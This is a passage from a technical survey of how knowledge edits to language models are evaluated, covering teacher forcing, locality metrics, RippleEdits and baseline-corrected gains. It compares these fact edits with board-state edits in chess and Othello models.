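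When an edited model keeps writing after a correct answer, whether the edit counts as a failure depends on what the model adds. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen but kept repeating his name. Another, whose target answer was "April 1st", wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd", which is a factual error. The prompt also affects the score. Adding a task instruction raised the score of FT-M, a fine-tuning method, from 20.2% to 52.8% with the same edits. Some of the lost score therefore reflects how the model ends its answers. Measuring how often an unedited model spoils a correct answer by continuing would be a useful control. How well an edit holds up in longer text is a separate question.

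More recent results confirm that teacher forcing can inflate an edit's score, but the amount varies widely. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applied a long series of edits to Llama 3.1, one at a time, and tested them all at the end. AlphaEdit scored 91.2% under teacher forcing but 60.4% when the model wrote freely. Their method, GLIME, fell only from 93.7% to 83.0%. On reworded questions, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher when the model wrote freely (51.4%) than under teacher forcing (49.7%), so no fixed correction can turn a teacher-forced score into a realistic one.

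### Why locality scores miss side effects

A locality score should measure how much an edit has disturbed facts it was meant to leave alone. Liu and colleagues argue that the common scores don't do this, because they compare the edited model's output with a reference answer in the dataset rather than with the same model's output before the edit.

Unedited Llama 3 answered 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions, and another language model judged whether its answers agreed with the reference answers. Only about 33% did, so for the other 67%, an edit had no correct answer to preserve.

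When Llama 3's answers agreed with the dataset, only 0.5% of them passed an exact match, because the model rarely used the expected words. For example, "MIT" fails if the expected answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Token accuracy under teacher forcing was almost as high on questions the model got wrong (37.6%) as on those it answered correctly (40.6%), so it was a poor measure of whether the model knew the answer.

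These faults produce odd results. On ZsRE, the unedited model has a locality score of 38.6%, while the model edited with MEMIT scores 43.3%. Taken literally, these scores mean that 2,000 edits improved the model's memory of facts they should not have affected.

MEMIT uses a penalty to protect existing knowledge. Liu and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty by a factor of 10,000 and compared the usual neighbourhood score on CounterFact with a direct measure of change, the share of unrelated prompts for which the model's most likely next token stayed the same after the edit. As they weakened the penalty, the neighbourhood score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, but the share of prompts with an unchanged next token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. On ZsRE, this share fell from 82.6% to 29.4%, while the usual score rose from 39.4% to 42.9%.

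Their proposed replacement needs no reference answer. For an unrelated question q, it compares the k most likely next tokens before and after the edit:

top-k overlap = (number of tokens in both lists) / k

Liu and colleagues also use KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The unedited model gets a perfect score on both KL divergence and top-1 overlap, since it hasn't changed. Both measures also rank editing methods more consistently across datasets. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on CounterFact and ZsRE and measured the agreement between the two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. The agreement was 0.97 for top-1 overlap and −0.09 when they used the neighbourhood score on CounterFact and token accuracy on ZsRE.

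The new measure can exaggerate damage, however, because it depends only on the first token. If a model used to write "The tower is in Seattle" and now writes "Seattle", its first token has changed but it has kept the fact. This could happen on ZsRE, where the target answers are usually bare names but Park and colleagues counted 4,902 answers from unedited Llama 3 that began with "the". Edits that teach the model to answer with a name could change its style on every question, which might also explain why token accuracy rose after editing.

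Park and colleagues' strict neighbourhood score avoids much of this problem. It uses only facts that the model answered correctly before the edits, so every failure is a change. CounterFact's prompts are also unfinished sentences, which leave less room for a change in style. By this score, the model lost 69% of these neighbouring facts after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit. The loss with SUIT was 25.8%, so editing does not have to do as much damage as AlphaEdit did. The test covers only facts close to the edited one, so neither figure measures how much knowledge the model lost overall.

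### Multi-hop questions and RippleEdits

The tests so far cover the edited fact and the facts that should stay the same. Multi-hop questions test whether the model can use the new fact. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the right answer to "Which river flows through the city where the Space Needle stands?" becomes the Seine. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of such questions for which the edited model gives the new final answer.

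MQuAKE is a dataset built for this purpose. On a corrected version of it, Jung and colleagues measured multi-hop accuracy of 7.9% for AlphaEdit and 18.4% for GLIME. These are among the lowest scores in the field, but a wrong answer can have at least three causes:

- The edit is missing. In the same experiment, AlphaEdit's model stated the edited fact only 60.4% of the time when it wrote freely.
- The model doesn't know the other fact, for example that the Seine flows through Paris.
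- The model knows both facts but can't combine them, with or without an edit.

A wrong answer to a question that takes several steps may mean that the edit failed, or that the model struggles with such questions anyway. To tell which, researchers would need the unedited model's accuracy on similar questions about unedited facts. Jung and colleagues also gave the model multiple-choice questions, whose options were the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain". AlphaEdit scored 43.4% and GLIME 63.3%. Choosing an answer that uses the new fact was evidently much easier than producing one through several steps.

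#### The six RippleEdits criteria

RippleEdits, the benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built to measure ripple effects, handles this problem better. It has six criteria, covering facts up to two steps away from the edit. Applied to the Space Needle, they look like this:

| Criterion | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Update facts that follow by a logical rule | The Space Needle is in France, because Paris is |
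| Compositionality I | Combine the new fact with a fact about the new object | The river in the Space Needle's city is the Seine |
| Compositionality II | Use the new fact when a question names something else that leads to the subject | The tower with the SkyCity restaurant is in Paris |
| Subject aliasing | Give the new answer for other names of the subject | "The Needle" is in Paris |
| Preservation | Keep the other answers when a relation allows several | Adding an architect doesn't remove the existing ones |
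| Relation specificity | Keep unrelated facts about the subject | The Space Needle opened in 1962 |

Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model could state the new fact afterwards, and a question only if the unedited model had the knowledge to answer it. For example, before asking about a person's new siblings, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children. This filtering left GPT-2, the smallest of their five main models, with 29% of the questions about recently added facts and 71% of those about popular subjects. It left LLaMA, an early Meta model with 7 billion parameters, with 44% and 87%. Without the filter, many of the excluded questions would have counted as failures of the edit when the model simply lacked the knowledge to answer them.

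The filter also makes the scores look better in one respect, because they cover only edits that took hold and so are not overall success rates. The grading is fairly generous too. The model writes up to 20 tokens and passes if they include any accepted name for the right answer, even if it adds something false.

Even so, methods that edit weights averaged only 38% to 66%. Scores varied widely between criteria. Subject aliasing scores were never below 86.8%, but for GPT-2, averaged over three groups of facts, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization, 37.9% on compositionality I and 37.7% on compositionality II. Scores also depended on which facts were edited. With GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more connected facts to update.

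In-context editing, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, got the best results. It puts the new fact in the prompt before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". Averaged over the three groups of facts, it beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. On compositionality I for recent facts, it scored 74.8% and ROME scored 47.8%. This is a valuable control because it shows that the model often knew the second fact and could combine it with the new one, so much of ROME's shortfall comes from the edit.

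Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA. The model still gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and gave another wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. In most of these failures, the edit changed the model's response about a related fact but did not produce the correct answer.

#### Newer RippleEdits results

Park and colleagues ran the benchmark on 100 edits about popular subjects:

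| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Compositionality I | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Compositionality II | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Preservation | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Relation specificity | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

On RippleEdits, AlphaEdit averages 55% over all six criteria but 23% over the three that test consequences (logical generalization and the two kinds of compositionality). A single average over all six can therefore greatly overstate how well an edit spreads to the facts that follow from it.

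The zeros for compositionality II may occur because these methods attach the new fact to the subject's name, which a compositionality II question doesn't contain. For example, a question about the tower with the SkyCity restaurant may never activate what the edit stored under "Space Needle". But Cohen and colleagues found that MEMIT scored 21.2% on this criterion with GPT-2 and popular subjects, so failure isn't inevitable. A score of zero for every method could also come from a problem with the questions or the model.

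The low scores in MEMIT's column are weak evidence of how well a successful edit spreads, because most of the edits had probably failed or damaged the model. MEMIT scored 13.1% on subject aliasing, which hardly tests anything beyond the edited fact, compared with 100% in Cohen and colleagues' test on GPT-2.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for GPT-J. The share of related facts that changed as they should was 60.5% for ROME, 58.2% for MEMIT and 66.8% for AlphaEdit. With each method, an even larger share of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong, at 65.9%, 65.9% and 71.2% respectively.

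These results and Park and colleagues' come from the same benchmark, but the two teams combined its questions differently and may have used different models. AlphaEdit's 66.8% therefore doesn't show that edits have started to spread well since 2025. AlphaEdit's perfect preservation score is also consistent with its loss of 71.2%. Preservation covers only the other answers to the edited relation, such as a person's other siblings, while Huang and colleagues also counted damage to different relations.

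### Which tests are strict, and which fail for other reasons

A test can mislead in two directions. A model can pass it although something is wrong, or fail it although the edit is sound.

| Test | How a model can pass despite a fault | How a sound edit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy or paraphrase, new object likelier than old | It would give a third answer | Seldom |
| Efficacy or paraphrase, every token ranked first | Seldom | It gives the new answer in other words |
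| Token accuracy under teacher forcing | The supplied tokens give away the rest | It gives the new answer in other words |
| Free generation without a cut | The judge makes a mistake | It adds repetition or an error to the right answer |
| Neighbourhood score, old object likelier than new | It now gives a third answer | The unedited model already preferred the wrong object |
| Locality measured against a reference answer | It guesses the later tokens from the earlier ones | The unedited model never gave that answer |
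| Multi-hop accuracy without a filter | It reaches the answer by chance | It lacks the other fact or can't combine the two |
| RippleEdits with its filter | The right answer appears among wrong ones | It knows both facts but can't combine them |

The standard comparisons of old and new objects are lenient towards fact edits, so they can't explain why fact edits look worse than board edits. Requiring the full answer to come first is strict, but good methods still pass for the edited fact itself. Unfiltered multi-hop accuracy is the least reliable evidence of a failed edit, even though its very low scores are the most striking.

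The best evidence that fact edits spread badly comes from the questions in RippleEdits about an edit's consequences. Cohen and colleagues removed questions that the model had no way to answer and graded the rest generously, but the edits still spread poorly, at least for the editing methods and models they tested. The same model often did better when the new fact was put in its prompt instead.

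## How to match the tests and correct for baselines

Chess edits score about 90%, but an unedited chess model already scores about 41% on the same test. Unedited language models score from 0% to 38% on tests of a new fact, depending on the dataset. A fair comparison has to correct for these baselines on both sides. It also requires deciding which fact test is most similar to the test for legal chess moves, and that choice affects the result much more than the baselines do.

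### Baseline-corrected gain

The correction is a single fraction:

baseline-corrected gain = (edited score − unedited score) / (ceiling − unedited score)

The unedited score is what the same model gets on the same test without an edit. The ceiling is the score we would expect from a perfect edit. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. It is 100% for a perfect edit, 0% for an edit that does nothing, and negative for an edit that lowers the score.

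In chess, a reasonable ceiling is the unedited model's score on the original board. There, the board in the transcript and the board used for grading are the same, so any illegal moves are the model's ordinary mistakes. Karvonen's 16-layer model played legal moves 99.9% of the time under these conditions, which gives

(92.0 − 40.5) / (99.9 − 40.5) = 51.5 / 59.4 = 87%

The Othello test counts errors, so its ceiling is zero errors and the fraction simplifies to 1 − (edited errors / unedited errors). For Li and colleagues' natural boards, this is 1 − 0.12/2.68, or 96%.

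| Board edit | Unedited | Edited | Ceiling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 16-layer model (Karvonen) | 40.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 87% |
| Chess, 8-layer model (Karvonen) | 41.0% | 90.4% | 99.8% | 84% |
| Chess, LMPM (Davis and colleagues) | 41.0% | 88.8% | 99.7% | 81% |
| Othello, natural boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 errors | 0.12 errors | 0 errors | 96% |
| Othello, unnatural boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 errors | 0.06 errors | 0 errors | 98% |

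The linear Othello edits by Nanda and colleagues give similar results, with 96% for flipped discs and 99% for erased ones. The 81% figure is slightly less reliable than the others because Davis and colleagues measured the edited and unedited scores on different samples of positions.

The correction lowers the chess scores by only 5 to 7 points, but it matters more for weak edits. For example, Karvonen's edit to the first layer of his smaller model, which left 7.7% of moves legal, has a gain of −57%.

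The correction also makes tests with different baselines easier to compare. If the chess teams had deleted random pieces and the unedited model had scored 95%, an edited score of 92% would be a loss, even though Karvonen reports the same score as a success.

### An edit with a 41% success rate and almost no gain

A result from Davis and colleagues shows how misleading an uncorrected score can be. Besides their ordinary probes, they tested edits built with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is trained to rewrite a model's activation vector as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single concept, which would make edits more precise. The autoencoders Davis and colleagues used turned vectors of 768 numbers into 12,288 features.

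The team derived edits from these features in two ways. In the first, they trained a probe on the features and converted its weights back into a direction in the residual stream. In the second, they took the difference between the average features for positions where a piece stood on a given square and the average for positions where it didn't.

Their abstract gives a success rate of 88% for linear probes and 41% for edits based on sparse autoencoders. The unedited model also scores 41.0% on the target board. If the edited score for autoencoders rounds to 41%, it is below 41.5%, so the gain is less than (41.5 − 41.0) / (99.7 − 41.0), or about 1%. The corresponding gain for linear probes is 81%, a much larger difference than the roughly twofold one the raw rates suggest.

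Davis and colleagues recognise this in the body of the article. The improvement over the unedited model is statistically significant (p = 7.19 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.40 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the two kinds of edit), but in a sample of 403,848 cases even a tiny difference can be distinguished from chance. They judge the improvement too small to be useful in practice. Their explanation is that an autoencoder learns whatever features help it reconstruct the activations, and these need not match chess concepts such as a bishop on a particular square.

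### The same correction for fact edits

For fact edits, the baseline depends heavily on how researchers choose the facts. It is low on CounterFact, and Park and colleagues fixed it at 0% there by keeping only facts that the model already knew, so their raw score equals the gain from editing. They couldn't filter ZsRE this way because only 144 of 19,086 questions would have remained. They kept all the questions, so the unedited model scored 35.9% for efficacy and 34.8% for paraphrases through partial credit.

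The table shows the correction applied to Llama 3, with a ceiling of 100%. The figures from Liu and colleagues were taken after 2,000 edits in one batch, and those from Park and colleagues after 1,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Test and method | Efficacy, unedited to edited | Gain | Paraphrase, unedited to edited | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, MEMIT (Liu and colleagues) | 7.6% to 97.4% | 97% | 10.5% to 80.3% | 78% |
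| CounterFact, AlphaEdit (Liu and colleagues) | 7.6% to 95.6% | 95% | 10.5% to 77.2% | 75% |
| CounterFact, strict, MEMIT (Park and colleagues) | 0% to 76.2% | 76% | 0% to 74.0% | 74% |
| CounterFact, strict, AlphaEdit (Park and colleagues) | 0% to 97.3% | 97% | 0% to 88.7% | 89% |
| CounterFact, strict, SUIT (Park and colleagues) | 0% to 99.7% | 100% | 0% to 90.3% | 90% |
| ZsRE, fine-tuning of one layer (Park and colleagues) | 35.9% to 34.8% | −2% | 34.8% to 34.0% | −1% |
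| ZsRE, MEMIT (Park and colleagues) | 35.9% to 89.3% | 83% | 34.8% to 85.7% | 78% |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit (Park and colleagues) | 35.9% to 93.5% | 90% | 34.8% to 88.7% | 83% |
| ZsRE, SUIT (Park and colleagues) | 35.9% to 95.2% | 93% | 34.8% to 85.7% | 78% |

The fine-tuning result closely resembles the one for sparse autoencoders. The model scored 34.8%, which was slightly worse than before the edits, although that figure alone would suggest that about a third of the edits worked. Fine-tuning also badly damaged the model, since none of its responses to neighbouring questions still began with the same token as before.

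The correction changes little for the methods that work, lowering efficacy by at most 6 points and paraphrase scores by at most 8. Results for other models are at least as good. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit's gains for GPT-J are almost 100% on efficacy and 97% on paraphrases, and its gains for Qwen2.5 are 92% and 85%.

The formula doesn't work for locality. An unedited model has changed nothing, so its score is already the ceiling and the denominator is zero. For facts that should stay the same, the useful figure is the share that did.

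### Which fact test does a legal move resemble?

Correcting for baselines shows how far each edit moved its own score, but not whether the scores measure the same kind of success. An edited language model has to answer questions about the new fact or its consequences, whereas an edited chess model only has to choose a move. There are two plausible ways to match the tests.

**Reading A treats a legal move as the counterpart of efficacy.** The game model passes if it stops moving the deleted piece and makes some other legal move, much as a language model stops answering "Seattle" after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris. Efficacy is arguably the harder test, because the language model must also answer "Paris", while a deletion doesn't require any particular move.

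**Reading B: a legal move is like a one-hop consequence.** The edit changes the model's record of what stands on c2, but the test checks only the model's moves, whose legality follows from the position and the rules of chess. On this view, the right comparison is with a question such as "Which country is the Space Needle in?"

The difference in how researchers make the two kinds of edit favours Reading B. The efficacy test uses the same prompt as the optimisation, so it measures whether the optimisation succeeded. Karvonen trained his probes only to recognise pieces, so his test measures an effect that they weren't trained to produce. However, he chose the layers and strength of the edit by looking at the resulting moves, which weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it.

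### How many moves depend on a consequence

Karvonen's results allow a direct check, because he graded the edited model's moves on both boards. For the 16-layer model, 85.4% of the moves were legal on the original board and 92.0% were legal on the target board.

The moves that matter most are those that are legal only on the target board, such as the queen's move to c2 after the pawn there has gone. A model can hardly arrive at such a move just by avoiding the deleted piece. Karvonen doesn't report how many there were, but his two percentages set limits on the number:

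1. Of all the moves, 8.0% are illegal on the target board. Each of these is either legal on the original board or illegal on both.
2. Suppose all 8.0% are illegal on both boards. They then account for 8.0 of the 14.6 points that are illegal on the original board. The remaining 6.6% must be legal only on the target board.
3. Suppose instead that all 8.0% are legal on the original board. No move is then illegal on both boards, so the whole 14.6% must be legal only on the target board.

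The true share therefore lies between 6.6% and 14.6%. The same reasoning gives 8.6% to 18.2% for the 8-layer model.

| Moves after the edit | 16-layer model | 8-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal on both boards | 77.4% to 85.4% | 72.2% to 81.8% |
| Legal only on the target board | 6.6% to 14.6% | 8.6% to 18.2% |
| Legal only on the original board | 0% to 8.0% | 0% to 9.6% |
| Illegal on both boards | 0% to 8.0% | 0% to 9.6% |

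The answer is probably within these ranges. When an edit is too weak, the failures are normally moves that are legal on the original board, while an edit that is too strong produces moves that are illegal on both the original and edited boards. Using one fixed strength for every position is likely to produce some of each.

Without the edit, 99.9% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on the original board, so at most 0.1% can have been legal only on the target board. The edit raised that share to at least 6.6%. A general loss of accuracy about the model's own pieces is an unlikely explanation, because it would also produce moves onto squares those pieces still occupy, which are illegal on both boards. There are many more such squares than the one the edit emptied, but at most 8.0% of the moves were illegal on both boards.

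The fall in legality on the original board, from 99.9% to 85.4%, is therefore partly a sign of success. Simply barring the deleted piece's square would not cause this fall, because the model would then almost never move the queen to c2.

Even so, between 77.4% and 85.4% of the moves were legal on both boards. These moves show that the model had stopped moving one piece and was still playing sensibly with the others, but not that it had worked out anything new. Reading A is therefore the better description of most of the chess score, and Reading B fits only a small part of it.

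That small part may still be as large as we should expect. Removing one piece usually opens up only a few new moves, and a strong player might not want any of them. To estimate the expected share, researchers could find another game that reaches the target board and count how often the unedited model chooses one of the new moves. That share would be the proper ceiling for this part of the test. Without it, we can say that the model uses some consequences of a deletion, but not what proportion it misses.

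Othello doesn't have this problem, because every change in the legal moves is a consequence of the flipped disc and the test covers all of these changes. The 96% gain therefore measures how well the model follows consequences, and Reading B fits Othello much better than it fits chess.

### The comparison under each reading

The next table uses the same two fact-editing methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT, for both readings. The efficacy and paraphrase figures are the gains for Llama 3 given above. The consequence figures are raw scores, because neither team reports the unedited model's scores.

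| | Board edits | Fact edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A: a legal move is like efficacy | Chess 81% to 87%, Othello 96% to 98% | Efficacy 90% to 100%, paraphrase 75% to 90% | Fact edits match or beat chess edits and are close to Othello edits on efficacy |
| Reading B: a legal move is like a one-hop consequence | Chess 81% to 87%, Othello 96% to 98% | Logical generalization 21% to 26%, compositionality I 48% to 50% (Park and colleagues); related facts 67% (Huang and colleagues, AlphaEdit only) | Board edits stay well ahead |

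#### Under Reading A

If making a legal move is treated as the equivalent of efficacy, the gap between chess and fact edits closes or reverses. The fact edits were also made under harder conditions, because AlphaEdit and SUIT had to store at least 1,000 edits in one set of weights, while each board edit affected a single run of an otherwise untouched model.

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) removed this handicap by making 120 CounterFact edits one at a time and restoring the original weights after each. ROME scored 100% for efficacy on both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, and 80% and 81% respectively for paraphrases. The baseline must be close to zero, because GPT-2 XL scored only 0.8% on both tests when Cao and colleagues tried changing its activations at the first layer, which had practically no effect. Almost all of ROME's efficacy score is therefore a gain over the baseline,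 and its paraphrase scores are close to the lowest of the chess gains.

The chess results look even weaker when counted by edit instead of by move. An efficacy score is the share of edits that passed, but Karvonen's 92.0% is a share of moves, and as few as 60% of his edits may have passed in full.

The weaker of two objections to this reading is that a chess model also has to keep track of the pieces the edit didn't touch, or it will make illegal moves with them. Efficacy doesn't test whether unrelated facts survive an edit, so a fair comparison might combine it with locality. Park and colleagues report such a combination, the harmonic mean of strict efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3, it is 86.8% for SUIT, about level with chess, but only 55.8% for AlphaEdit. Much of that damage comes from accumulated edits, however. With single edits, Cao and colleagues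 found that 86% to 99% of unrelated facts survived ROME and MEMIT, so locality doesn't change the result much when we compare one board edit with one fact edit.

The better objection is that some moves do depend on a consequence of the edit. At least 6.6% of the edited model's moves were impossible on the original board, and an efficacy test measures nothing equivalent. A language model can pass that test by giving the one answer the edit was optimised to produce, whereas the queen's move to c2 was not an optimisation target. In Othello, this objection applies to the entire score, so comparing it with efficacy understates what those edits achieve.

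#### Under Reading B

If a legal move is like a one-hop consequence, fact edits do much worse than board edits. Their figures of 48% to 50% are at least 31 points below the lowest chess gain. Cao and colleagues found lower scores when they tested ROME and MEMIT on 120 RippleEdits cases about popular subjects. On Llama 2, the methods installed 99% and 98% of the new facts but scored 20% and 18% on compositionality I, which combines the new fact with a fact about the new object. They scored 4% and 3% on compositionality II, where the question names something else that leads to the subject. Cao and colleagues made the edits one at a time, so the accumulation of edits can't explain these failures.

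These scores lack an unedited baseline, so the real gains could be even lower. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, an edit gives the musician Prince a different sibling, and the test asks for the sibling's profession. If the old and new siblings have the same profession, a model unaffected by the edit will still answer correctly. Similarly, a chess move that is legal on both the original and edited boards doesn't show whether the edit worked.

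The same study reports high scores for edits that mostly failed, but these scores probably aren't evidence of a high baseline. In some experiments, Cao and colleagues left the weights of GPT-2 XL alone and changed its feed-forward activations as it ran. One version installed the new fact in only 5% of cases and the other in 2%. Yet they scored 41% and 38% on compositionality I, well above ROME's 22% on the same model, and 100% on subject aliasing. A model that seldom gives the new answer under the subject's usual name can hardly give it every time under another name, so the scores most likely cover only the few edits that took hold, perhaps two to six out of 120. If so, they are too unreliable to serve as a baseline or to justify ranking these edits above ROME.

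Missing ceilings, by contrast, make fact edits look worse than they are. Cohen and colleagues' in-context edits scored 74.8% on one set of questions, compositionality I with recently added facts, so the ceiling for that set is at least 74.8%. ROME scored 47.8%, which is at most 64% of the possible gain (47.8 / 74.8), and less if the unedited model answers any of the questions correctly. Even at 64%, ROME is 17 to 23 points behind the chess edits.

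It is less clear that AlphaEdit's 66.8% on GPT-J, reported by Huang and colleagues, is worse than Karvonen's result. If GPT-J could answer only 77% of those questions after a perfect edit, AlphaEdit's gain would be 87%, the same as Karvonen's. But AlphaEdit also changed GPT-J's answers from right to wrong on 71.2% of the facts that should have stayed the same. A chess model with comparable damage to its record of the other pieces would presumably play many illegal moves, which would lower its score, whereas the 66.8% doesn't account for the damage to GPT-J.

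A more serious difficulty for Reading B is that chess and fact tests have different pass marks. Any legal move will do in chess, but a consequence question usually has one right answer. We can estimate how much this matters from the 200 ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, in which the model gave the old answer only 20.5% of the time. Suppose that a model passed a consequence question whenever it avoided the old answer. A method that scores s under the normal rules would then score

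1 − 0.205 × (1 − s)

For normal scores between 20% and 50%, the result is 84% to 90%, which is close to the raw scores for chess. This rule is too generous, since it would accept evasions and unrelated text, while a chess model that produces nonsense fails. The calculation also assumes that the 200 failures are typical. Still, the result shows that avoiding the old answer is much easier than finding the new one, and most of the chess score requires only avoiding the old answer.

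The best objection to Reading B is that choosing a legal move may be closer to stating the edited fact than to drawing a conclusion from it. A language model can state that the Space Needle is in Paris, so answering a question about the country or the river takes a further step. A chess model can't state that c2 is empty because it only outputs moves, and it was trained to turn positions into moves on every game in its training data. The two tasks also require different knowledge. The same few rules connect every chess position to its legal moves, but to get from the Space Needle to the Seine, a language model needs a separate fact about Paris that may have appeared only occasionally in its training data.

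This objection also applies to Othello, though the pass mark there is still strict and avoidance isn't enough to meet it. Edited game models might be better at following consequences because training drilled them in exactly those consequences. If so, the Othello result reflects a real difference between the two kinds of model, and changing the metric won't remove it.

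## How to test a board edit on other move orders, other squares and the rules

Each strict fact test has a counterpart in board games. A reworded question corresponds to another order of moves that reaches the same position. Neighbouring facts correspond to the other squares on the board, and multi-hop questions correspond to consequences of the rules, such as checks and pins. Most existing evidence comes from models with unedited boards. It shows how consistent a model's own board is, which is probably only an upper limit on how consistent an edited board would be.

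| Fact test | Board counterpart | Unedited game models | Edited game models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same edit after two move orders that reach the same position | Near-perfect agreement in Othello, indirect evidence in chess | No known test |
| Locality | The other 63 squares keep their contents | Accurate square by square, less so for whole boards | Single examples, and no known count of changed squares |
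| Multi-hop | Captures, opened lines, checks and pins follow the new position | Almost all moves are legal | Good results for captures in Othello, no known test of checks or pins in chess |

### Another order of moves

The chess openings 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 reach the same position. A researcher would run the equivalent of a paraphrase test on a board edit by using the same vector to delete the e4 pawn after each opening, then checking whether the model's predictions still agreed. The two games must also allow the same castling moves and en passant captures, since these depend on earlier moves as well as on where the pieces stand.

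Board edits start with an advantage on this test. ROME fits each edit to one prompt, so a rewording tests the edit on a prompt it wasn't fitted to. Karvonen took his vectors from probes trained on 10,000 games and used the same vector for a pawn on c2 in every transcript. His results on 5,000 test positions therefore already show that the vectors work, on average, across many transcripts.

The average doesn't show why some edits fail. With a legal-move rate of 92.0%, edits might fail in certain positions regardless of move order, or the same edit might work after one move order and fail after another. Comparing pairs of transcripts that reach the same position by different move orders would distinguish these explanations, but no known study has tested edited boards this way.

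#### Compression and distinction

A version of the test exists for unedited models. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking single moves can make a model look much better than it is. Their example is a Connect Four variant with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

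They therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether a model treats two routes to the same position alike. In Othello, it works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 random games and choose a board that two different move sequences reached.
2. After one of these sequences, let the model continue the game to the end 30 times, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%.
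3. Check the same continuations after the other sequence. If any move there fails to clear 1%, the model fails for that pair.

The distinction test uses two different boards from games of the same length. Some continuations are legal on one board but not on the other, and the test compares the shortest of these with the ones that the model treats as legal on only one board:

- Recall is the share of the real differences that the model's predictions reflect.
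- Precision is the share of the differences in the model's predictions that are real.

Vafa and colleagues ran both tests on two Othello models from Li and colleagues, who had trained one model on random games and the other on championship games. A perfect score on each test is 1.

| Othello model | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
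| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The ceiling is therefore close to 1 for the model trained on random games, which is also the model on which board edits work so well. A compression score of 0.98 requires very consistent predictions. Each pair is tested on about 1,500 predictions (30 continuations of about 50 moves), and a single disagreement fails the pair. If disagreements were independent, the model could pass 98% of pairs only if they occurred no more than about once in 75,000 predictions.

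The same strictness makes the championship model's score of 0.00 hard to interpret. A model whose predictions were inconsistent 1% of the time would have practically no chance of passing. Human players also avoid many legal moves, so a model trained on their games may give such a move a probability of 1.1% after one sequence and 0.9% after another. The score shows that the model's predictions depend on move order, but not that the model lacks a representation of the board.

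The 0.98 is weak evidence about different routes to the same position in the middle of a game. Random games soon diverge, so the boards that two out of 1,000 games share probably come mostly from the first few moves.

Both tests would adapt well to board edits. Suppose an edit is meant to turn board A into board B, and a real game reaches B with the same player to move. The edited model, given the transcript for A, should make the same predictions as the unedited model given the transcript for B. Its predictions should also differ from the unedited model's predictions for A wherever the two boards allow different moves. Researchers could start by comparing only predictions of the next move, which avoids the question of how long an edit lasts. The comparison needs a target board that legal play can reach, which rules out the unnatural boards that Li and colleagues used.

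#### Similar activations after different transcripts

The closest evidence for chess comes from Davis and colleagues, who compared activations in their unedited model. They ran 200,000 move sequences through it, grouped the sequences by final position, and kept the positions that many different sequences had reached. They then compared the activation vectors within each group using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

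In every layer, vectors for the same position were more alike than vectors for randomly paired positions (p < 0.001). The difference was about 0.5 to 1 standard deviations of the random-pair similarity in the early layers and more than 5 in some of the deepest. Davis and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is path independent, meaning that it reflects the position and not the order of moves that led to it, and that researchers could therefore apply the same edit wherever a position recurs.

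That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Move sequences that reach the same position normally share most of their moves and leave the same player to move. Randomly paired positions often differ in both respects, so a model could pass this comparison by tracking little more than the opening and the stage of the game. A harder comparison would use positions that differ by a single piece, since a board edit has to create exactly that difference.

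A high similarity can also hide a difference that matters. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the distance between them is

√(2 − 2c)

At a similarity of 0.99, the distance between two vectors is 14% of the length of either one. That is enough for them to represent one square differently. The standard deviations show how reliably the vectors for one position resemble each other, but they don't measure the size of the remaining differences.

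The similarity is also greatest in the deepest layers, where Karvonen's edits achieved little. Two transcripts could produce similar vectors there simply because similar moves are likely to follow.

Finally, later layers use the last token's vector together with information that attention brings in from earlier tokens. Those earlier tokens differ between the two transcripts, so the same edit could persist in one and be partly undone in the other. Vafa and colleagues showed that a model can represent the right state and still behave inconsistently. They trained a transformer on random routes through Manhattan, and a probe on its last layer identified the current intersection 99% of the time. Almost every turn the model predicted was valid. Yet its compression score was only 0.50, so half the time it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place.

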